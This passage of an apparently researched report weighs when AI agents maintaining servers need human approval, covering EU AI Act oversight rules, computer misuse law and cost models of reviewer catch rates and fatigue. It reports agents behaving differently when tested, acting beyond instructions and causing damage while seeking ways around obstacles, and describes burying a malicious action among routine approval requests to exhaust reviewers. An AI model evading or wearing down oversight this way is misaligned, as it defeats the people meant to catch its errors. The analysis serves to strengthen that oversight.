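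On a looser reading, the designers and operators have already made the decision by choosing the reviewer, writing its rules and setting the point at which it calls a person. The reviewer only applies their policy. The agencies accept some arrangements of this kind, since they recommend a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run. They also want agents to "stop and escalate" to a person in uncertain situations, which requires an agent to judge for itself whether it is uncertain.

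Both readings allow a model to ask for more approvals than people have specified, but they differ on whether it can decide that an action needs none. A company could satisfy both by writing a fixed list of actions that always go to a person, and letting the reviewer handle the rest and request further approvals. Auto mode permits this, because users can keep manual approval for particular commands. The preamble to the EU's AI Act describes a similar idea for high-risk AI, calling, where appropriate, for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*).

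The list has to be specific for this to work. With a rule like "ask before any high-impact action", the reviewing model still has to decide which actions are high-impact. "Ask before restarting 203.0.113.14" leaves much less to interpret. The company would still need to update the list whenever a server changed its role, because an outdated list could let the agent restart the payment server without asking.

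### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which is binding law, covers human oversight but applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems fall into two groups. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* mentions biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management. The second is AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that repairs a retailer's web servers almost certainly belongs to neither group.

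An agent at a water or electricity company is a closer case. The critical-infrastructure category covers AI that acts as a "safety component", and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows that term. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended only for automation, convenience, better performance or more efficient service don't count. An AI system that shuts a valve when pressure becomes dangerous would probably qualify. An agent that installs routine updates on the same company's servers probably would not, even though a bad update might also interrupt the water supply.

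The same amendment postponed the rules, so no company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Annex III obligations had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Union said that technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were both running late.

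When the article does apply, the provider will have to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In the text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must, as appropriate and proportionate, be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
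- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state"

Nothing on this list requires the system to wait for permission. In many cases, a person who can clearly see what the system is doing and reliably stop it could satisfy the list. But the stop has to be safe. Stopping an agent halfway through converting the shop's database could leave customers unable to order, so the software might first need to finish the conversion or restore the old database.

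For some systems, effective oversight may be impossible without approval in advance. The article requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Nobody can press a stop button in time to prevent a deletion that takes half a second, so a regulator could reasonably argue that a high-risk system that can make such deletions needs an approval step. That would be an interpretation of the general duty, and companies can't yet know whether regulators will adopt it.

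Article 14 explicitly requires confirmation before action in one case, remote biometric identification, which can mean recognising people from camera footage. An organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. EU lawmakers evidently could have written a similar rule for agents that change servers, but they did not.

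### Is approval ever a legal duty?

A company doesn't break the AI Act or US or UK computer misuse law merely by letting an agent restart the company's own web servers without human approval. Other obligations, such as a customer contract or industry rules, could still require a person to approve changes.

The UK government is considering new measures on agents. The plans it announced in October 2026 concern defence and response and, as described, would not make an agent wait for approval. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) warned of serious incidents in which AI systems act beyond their instructions. The minister promised stronger government cyber defences, a specialist team for major incidents involving agents, and a review of how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services. A week later the government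 proposed an amendment to that bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with further regulations and consultation to follow.

Voluntary guidance can still matter in a lawsuit. If an unapproved restart took down a customer's service, the customer might sue for negligence and cite the six agencies' advice as evidence of what a careful company would have done. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give that advice, especially where it uses terms as broad as "network egress".

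### An operator's yes is not the owner's permission

Suppose the agent has found a password for the recruitment firm's server, which hosts the company's careers page, and proposes to log in and install an update. If the operator replies "yes", the agent still doesn't have the firm's approval.

Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence for a person to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Access is unauthorised when the person has neither the right to control that kind of access nor consent from someone who has that right. An employee of the retailer can't give that consent on behalf of the recruitment firm, and the retailer can't either unless its contract with the firm says so.

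The intent doesn't have to concern a particular program, set of data or computer. An operator who told an agent to break into whatever it could find couldn't argue in defence that the instruction named no server. But the knowledge requirement protects people who make honest mistakes. If the company's inventory wrongly listed the careers server as its own, the operator probably didn't know the access was unauthorised.

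A confirmation can remove that protection. If the agent reports that "this server belongs to the recruitment firm, which hasn't authorised the work" and the operator still approves, the record is good evidence that the operator knew the work was unauthorised. The warning is also worth including because it prompts an honest operator to stop and ask the firm.

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, federal appeals judge Smith (2026) sets out what a company must show to sue under the provision at issue. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information. The access must also have caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. "Protected" computers include any used in interstate or foreign commerce, so the term covers those that run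 an ordinary web shop.

In an earlier case, users' consent was not enough to authorize a company's access to their accounts. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks, and its users let it into their Facebook accounts. It continued after Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop, and in 2016 the appeals court found it liable. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform may withdraw a third party's access even if users have voluntarily shared their passwords. An agent can therefore lose the platform owner's permission in the middle of a job that its operator has approved.

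Amazon tried to apply the same reasoning to Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an agent that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that it didn't permit this. In March 2026, a district court barred the agent from customers' Amazon accounts, finding that Amazon would probably win because customers' permission was not permission from Amazon. An appeals court lifted the ban in August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported in September that the appeals court had refused Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place.

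In the August ruling, the court decided who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent back instructions, but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. Smith concluded that the customer had accessed the site, using the agent as a tool. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the agent is not a person. Because the court decided that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed anything, it didn't need to decide whether anyone had authorisation, so the ruling does not establish that a user's approval is enough.

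This reasoning should give little reassurance to a company that runs an agent. If the user is the one accessing a site, responsibility for entering the recruitment firm's server would seem to fall on the operator or the company, not the agent's developer. The shopping case also involved customers using their own Amazon accounts, and Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to make them criminals. Breaking into another firm's server is much closer to the hacking that the law was written to prevent.

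The ruling is narrow in other respects. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result could change if a developer had more control over its agent or if the developer's servers contacted the website directly. Many agents that maintain networks do connect directly to their targets from remote servers. Amazon can still regulate customers' conduct through its terms of service, and the court left contract and negligence claims open.

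The detailed confirmation for the web servers therefore also needs to name who controls each machine and when they gave permission. For machines the company owns, an administrator with the right authority may be able to approve the action and authorise the access in one reply. Other employees may lack that authority, even if the agent accepts their replies.

### Caution, and approval as a formality

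The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. These priorities can limit the damage from each failure even when an organisation can't estimate how often an agent will fail. The agencies urge caution because little about agents can yet be predicted. A fault in one part of a system can spread to others, and agents may behave differently when they are being tested. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor, and leave logs too long and repetitive to review easily.

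They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all. The company might find that nobody needs its four archived sites. Shutting those down would leave fewer servers to update.

A critic could still doubt that mandatory approval helps. In Anthropic's trial, testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The agencies' list of recommendations for human approval sets no limit on the number of requests, so a company could comply on paper by having an administrator click "yes" 360 times a night. The list does include clear responsibility when something goes wrong. If whoever clicked is held responsible, the approval step may do more to shift blame to a tired administrator than to protect the servers.

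The AI Act requires awareness of automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause the bias. A provider may have no control over how many requests an administrator has already answered, or whether anyone else is on duty. The awareness requirement is also hard to enforce, because a regulator can check that a manual warns about over-reliance but not whether an administrator remembered the warning during a night shift.

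This objection applies most strongly to requiring approval for every action. The agencies recommend approval only for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, which on the web servers could mean twelve requests instead of 360. But a cautious company that reads "network egress" literally will generate so many requests that people stop reading them.

The agencies recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human approval, which is one way to find out whether an approval step works. During those tests, a company could slip in a few fake requests, such as one to restart the payment server at noon, with the software set to do nothing if someone approves. If administrators approve most of them, the company could cut the number of approval requests or remove the agent's power to restart that server.

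## Working out when an approval is worth its cost

Official guidance leaves each company to decide which actions are serious enough to need a person's approval. One way to decide is to compare the losses that asking for approval is likely to prevent with the cost of asking.

### The comparison

Suppose an agent proposes an action that has a probability p of being harmful, and the harm would cost L. A reviewer with a catch rate of c stops that share of harmful actions, so asking saves c × p × L on average. It costs the reviewer's time, r, and whatever the company loses while the agent waits, d. Asking is worth it when:

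c × p × L > r + d

The stakes in this example are invented. One command in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful command costs $200,000, so the expected loss is $200 per command without review. Asking an operator to approve a command takes two minutes of their time, which costs $2 at $60 an hour, and waiting for the answer costs nothing. The catch rates come from Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers.

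| Reviewer | Harmful commands the person stops | Saved per question | Smallest loss that justifies a $2 question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, average over the trial | 13.6% | $27 | $14,700 |
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $10 | $40,000 |
| Person added to an automated reviewer | 0.57% | $1.14 | $351,000 |

If the company has no other protection, even a poor reviewer is worth $2 at these stakes. But if an automated reviewer is already in place, the person adds only 0.57 percentage points (six commands out of 1,053), so each approval request costs more than it saves.

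If the potential loss is $20 million, the same 0.57 points are worth $114, and asking for approval is again worth its cost. This helps explain why Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its testers caught so little.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler rule, under which an agent should hand over a decision when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of a person's time divided by the cost of an error. If the person's time costs $2 and an error costs $200,000, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 1 in 100,000. But the rule assumes that the person is always right. If the person catches only 13.6% of errors, the threshold rises to 1 in 13,600, and for a person behind an automated reviewer it is about 1 in 570.

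Reviewers also reject harmless actions. If they do this to a share f of them, and each mistake costs k, the comparison becomes:

c × p × L > r + d + f × (1 − p) × k

Claude Code users reject 3% of everyday approval prompts. If nearly all the rejected actions were harmless and each rejection caused $50 of extra work, wrong rejections would add about $1.50 to the cost of each prompt, which is small when a prompt saves $27.

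The longer formula is more useful for comparing prompts. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, stating the consequence raised correct rejections from 45% to 75.8% and wrong rejections from 8.3% to 14.2%. At the invented stakes, the additional correct rejections are worth about $62 per question, while the additional wrong ones cost about $3.

Both formulas treat each action separately, but mistakes can spread, as when an agent copies a bad setting from the first server to the other eleven. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm from each unreviewed action grow as more actions go unreviewed. When the basic harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, considering each action separately would suggest never asking for approval, but the lowest-cost policy in the model is to review about a fifth of the actions. The model assumes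 that a review removes all the harm, so it overstates what a real reviewer would add. For the web servers, a single check between the first server and the rest could provide much of the benefit.

### Each needless question weakens the others

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a long session, so asking about harmless commands can make a person worse at catching harmful ones.

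Suppose the job on the web servers has 360 commands, thirty for each server, and the last command for each server is a restart. Each restart has an expected loss of $200, and every other command has an expected loss of $1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the catch rate drops from 17% to 5% after the fiftieth prompt.

If the agent asks only about the twelve restarts, the operator is fresh for all of them, and the questions save $408 and cost $24. If it asks about all 360 commands, the operator has answered more than 50 prompts before eleven of the restarts come up, and the questions save only about $167 and cost $720.

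*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found the same pattern in a simulation with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request until reliability reached a floor of 20%. When the software asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it asked about only the riskiest 64% of actions.

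An attacker could exploit this decline. In the same simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. When the software required approval for 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. When it required approval for 26%, the attack never succeeded at that volume, although a longer stream of routine actions eventually wore the reviewer down even at this lower rate.

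Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption that the reviewer tires. How quickly real people tire when approving an agent's actions is much less certain. In Yan's experiment, people who judged ten requests caught no more of the harmful ones than people who judged eighteen, but eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone.

Fatigue may not be the only reason. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report one and quicker to decide there was none. Searching an X-ray image is different from reading a command, but a reviewer who almost never sees a harmful request could easily develop the same habit. Sending reviewers fewer harmless requests makes harmful ones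 a larger share of what they see.

### When waiting is expensive

During an intrusion, the cost of delay, d, can outweigh everything else in the comparison. Suppose a detector reports that an intruder controls a web server, and the software proposes to disconnect the server. Suppose also that the detector is wrong one time in a hundred, that disconnecting a healthy server would lose $20,000 in sales, and that a real intruder does $300 of damage a minute.

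A perfect reviewer would save $200 per question by preventing mistaken shutdowns. But the intruder is real 99% of the time, so each minute of waiting costs an average of $297. To break even, a perfect reviewer would have to answer within about 40 seconds, and one who catches 13.6% of mistakes would have less than six seconds. A six-hour wait overnight would cost about $107,000.

If cutting off the payment server by mistake would cost $2 million, the same weak reviewer would save $2,720 per question and could take about nine minutes to answer. Asking is then worthwhile if somebody is on duty, but not if the request will wait until morning.

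The delay can also be much longer than the company expects. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of people's experiences with an agent called OpenClaw, describes a user whose agent ran on a machine without a screen. The approval requests never appeared, so the user kept a browser window open to authorise each step by hand. Other users objected when the agent asked again about steps they had already approved. Answering a repeated request takes as much of the user's time as answering a new one and is much less likely to prevent anything.

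Sometimes the agent can find an answer itself instead of asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information and can either search for it or ask. The higher the cost of interrupting someone, the more failed searches the agent should accept before asking. In one worked case, it asks immediately when the cost is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches at 8 units, and after six at 60 units.

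An agent that doesn't know whether 203.0.113.14 is a spare server should check who has recently connected to it before waking the operator at three in the morning. These checks should be read-only, because in Anthropic's incidents, agents did much of their damage while looking for ways around an obstacle.

### Five designs for the web servers

Suppose the company runs the maintenance job about 280 times, for a total of roughly 100,000 commands, of which 100 are harmful. The numbers and losses in this table are invented.

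| Kind of harmful action | Number | Loss from each |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from a misread request, such as posting an announcement on the forum | 20 | $5,000 |
| Reaches a machine outside the job, such as the recruitment firm's server | 20 | $50,000 |
| Can't be undone, such as deleting invoices or restarting the payment server at noon | 20 | $200,000 |
| Can be undone, such as installing a faulty update | 40 | $1,000 |

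The estimates below also depend on catch rates. They assume that an operator who confirms the objective notices half of the misread requests, which may be too high because few people recognised the flawed plans in the experiment by He and colleagues. They also assume that the network blocks all contact with outside machines. For a person asked about an irreversible action, the catch rate ranges from 17% (a fresh tester in Anthropic's trial) to 76% (a volunteer who saw the consequence stated).

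The automated reviewer catches between 46% and 89% of the first three kinds. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions when the request was vague, and the 89% figure comes from Anthropic's trial. The automated reviewer catches no faulty updates, because the operator asked for the update.

| Design | Interruptions per job | Errors caught | Errors missed | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
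| Objective confirmation alone | 1 | 10 | 90 | $50,000 |
| Objective confirmation, with scope enforced by the network | 1 | 30 | 70 | $1.05 million |
| Approval of irreversible actions only | 15 | 3 to 15 | 85 to 97 | $0.7 million to $3.0 million |
| Automated reviewer, with a person for exceptions | 1 or 2 | 28 to 53 | 47 to 72 | $2.3 million to $4.5 million |
| Unattended operation with rollback | 0 | 40, after the damage | 60 | Less than $40,000 |

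Confirming the objective catches only what the plan shows, so it misses the invoice folder and the outdated inventory.

Enforcing the scope adds about $1 million of protection without adding any questions, but someone has to keep the list of permitted machines up to date. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. A week of an administrator's time would still cost far less than one intrusion into another company's server. However, the network can't detect mistakes on permitted machines, which account for most of the expensive errors in this example.

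If only irreversible actions need approval, the reviewer gets about fifteen requests per job: twelve restarts and a few deletions or database conversions. This design can catch fewer errors than a simple confirmation yet prevent far more loss, because every error it catches would have cost $200,000. It also depends more than the other designs on how clearly each request describes the consequences.

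The automated reviewer does best, but its result depends on what happens to the actions it blocks. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless commands, as in Anthropic's earlier test, that is one or two per job. Between one in fifteen and one in nine of the blocked commands would be harmful, compared with one in a thousand of all commands. A person who reviews only the blocked commands therefore has much more reason to check carefully than one who reviews everything.

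That person can also approve dangerous actions that the reviewer blocked. In Anthropic's trial, testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked. If testers had made the final decision on every block, only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13%) would have been stopped. The testers didn't know that auto mode had blocked the commands, and a warning would probably have made them more careful. Even so, it's safer to leave the action blocked while the agent looks for another way, and to involve a person only when the agent can't continue.

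Rollback (restoring the previous version) helps only with the faulty updates. Unattended operation is therefore reasonable for the four archived sites, where the worst likely result is a broken page that few people see. For the shop, rollback is better used in addition to the other safeguards.

The company can also combine human approval with an automated reviewer. Suppose the reviewer performs at the bottom of its range, and people catch 5.2% of what it misses, as they did in the trial. Asking a person to approve all 100,000 commands would cost $200,000 and avoid about $145,000 of loss, before allowing for fatigue. Asking only about the 4,200 irreversible actions would cost $8,400 and avoid about $112,000. Human approval is therefore still worth paying for alongside an automated reviewer, as long as it is limited to the few actions that could do the most damage.

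### Where people keep approval now

Macedo examined fifty public agent loops and found that 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, affected production systems, involved money or reached the outside world. The loops came from one catalogue and Macedo classified them alone, so the figure may not represent agents in general.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to decide which actions need approval. The software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The number of approval requests depends on how many actions fall on neither list. Very broad categories will block safe work, while very detailed ones take a lot of effort to maintain.

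*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a prototype that used a small model to sort an agent's actions. It approved the routine ones, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. At that rate, a person would review about 36 commands in a 360-command job. Zhou dropped the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode. The article doesn't report what share of harmful actions the prototype caught, so we can't tell whether the 10% sent to people included most of them.

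Vorwerck's article is a set of customer stories on Anthropic's own website, but it includes useful examples of people who still approve some actions themselves. Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto approves each step by hand when working on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. One of the OpenClaw users similarly kept a single approval step for outgoing messages.

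Some products also ask for approval at the start and end of a task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the coding agent Devin has one checkpoint for its plan and another for the finished code change. The second checkpoint suits code better than server maintenance, where the finished work may already be live.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

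To estimate the catch rate that the formula requires, a company can plant harmful-looking requests and count how many the reviewer rejects, since an approval log doesn't provide that rate.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest that a bank's software occasionally insert a materially incorrect proposal and intercept it before it can take effect. If the records show that people approve by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings. It could no longer describe the agent as one whose every important action a person approves.

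In *EnterpriseVal*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) include reviewers' measured catch rate in an estimate of an AI system's financial value. A manager who proposes to save money by shortening reviews would also have to count the errors that the shorter reviews let through. The researchers hypothesize that reviewers will catch fewer than 70% of errors in fluent, well-referenced drafts, and a smaller share as errors become rarer. They tried parts of their system in a global bank but have not yet measured a catch rate there.

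For years, airports have used software that adds a stored image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the security officer notices. At many airports, officers who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before returning to the job. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers at one European airport detected 88% of the planted threats.

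That figure may overstate how well they detect real ones, because an officer who learns to recognise fakes will score well without getting better at finding weapons. When 51 officers judged a sample of the images, they found a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene in 34%. The rate was 65% for items lying loose in a tray and 8% for luggage.

A planted request to an administrator should therefore look like the agent's normal work. The company could copy a genuine request and change one important detail, such as replacing an archived site's address with the payment server's. A request to "delete everything" would mostly test whether the administrator reads requests at all, rather than whether they check the details.

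The company also needs to plant enough requests to estimate the catch rate precisely. If an administrator rejects three out of 20, the measured catch rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. With 27 rejections out of 200, the range narrows to about 9% to 19%. Planting 200 requests at one per job would take 200 jobs, so it makes sense to combine results from several administrators.

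Planted errors may improve a reviewer's attention as well as measure it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports seven attempts to help people find rare targets in images. The only one that worked was to include short periods with many targets and tell people how they had done, but it also made them report more targets that weren't there. In an approval step, that would mean more wrong rejections, and the company should include their cost in the comparison.

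### When nobody knows the odds

A serious objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows p or L for the disasters that matter most. A company that has run its agent for a year without losing its customer database still has little evidence about whether the chance of losing it per action is one in a million or one in a hundred million.

Suppose a disaster would cost $20 million, and that asking a reviewer costs $2 and catches 13.6% of the commands that would cause one. Asking is then worth the cost if a command's chance of causing a disaster is above about 1 in 1.4 million. To be 95% confident that the chance is lower than that, the company would need to see about four million commands run without a disaster. At 360 commands per job, that is more than 11,000 jobs.

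Other companies' experience doesn't fill the gap. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that data on real agent failures is scarce. Public databases mostly record failures that have become public, and companies tend not to disclose the subtler ones.

The agent's own estimate is a poor substitute. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approvals and hotel bookings, and the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the comparisons. One model's average estimate was almost right, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Training taught another model to do the comparison, but it still needed someone to supply p. It made nearly perfect choices about when to ask if the researchers told it how accurate its prediction was likely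 to be, but chose correctly only about 84% of the time without that information.

The formula can settle some cases without a good estimate. If the worst result of an action would cost less than $14.70, a $2 question to a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes isn't worth asking, even if the action is certain to be a mistake. Reading a version number is almost certainly in this group. Asking before deleting a database that has no backup is worth the $2 unless the chance of a mistake is extremely small. The company needs careful estimates only for actions between these extremes.

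It also has to judge L separately for each kind of action. Most of the 360 commands couldn't cause a $20 million loss, and assuming they could can make any question look worthwhile.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) suggests treating disasters differently, by setting a level of loss that would be unacceptable and limiting the probability of exceeding it. A company might decide that the chance of losing its customer database must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, even if a higher risk would be cheaper on average.

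Human approval does little to meet such a limit. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 without review, a person with a 13.6% catch rate reduces it only to about 1 in 1,160. An automated reviewer that blocks 89% would reduce it to about 1 in 9,100, which is still too high. Taking away the agent's permission to delete the database would reduce it much further, provided the agent can't get around the restriction. A tested backup makes the loss smaller instead. If it turns a $20 million loss into a $200,000 one, it cuts the expected loss by 99%, whatever p is.
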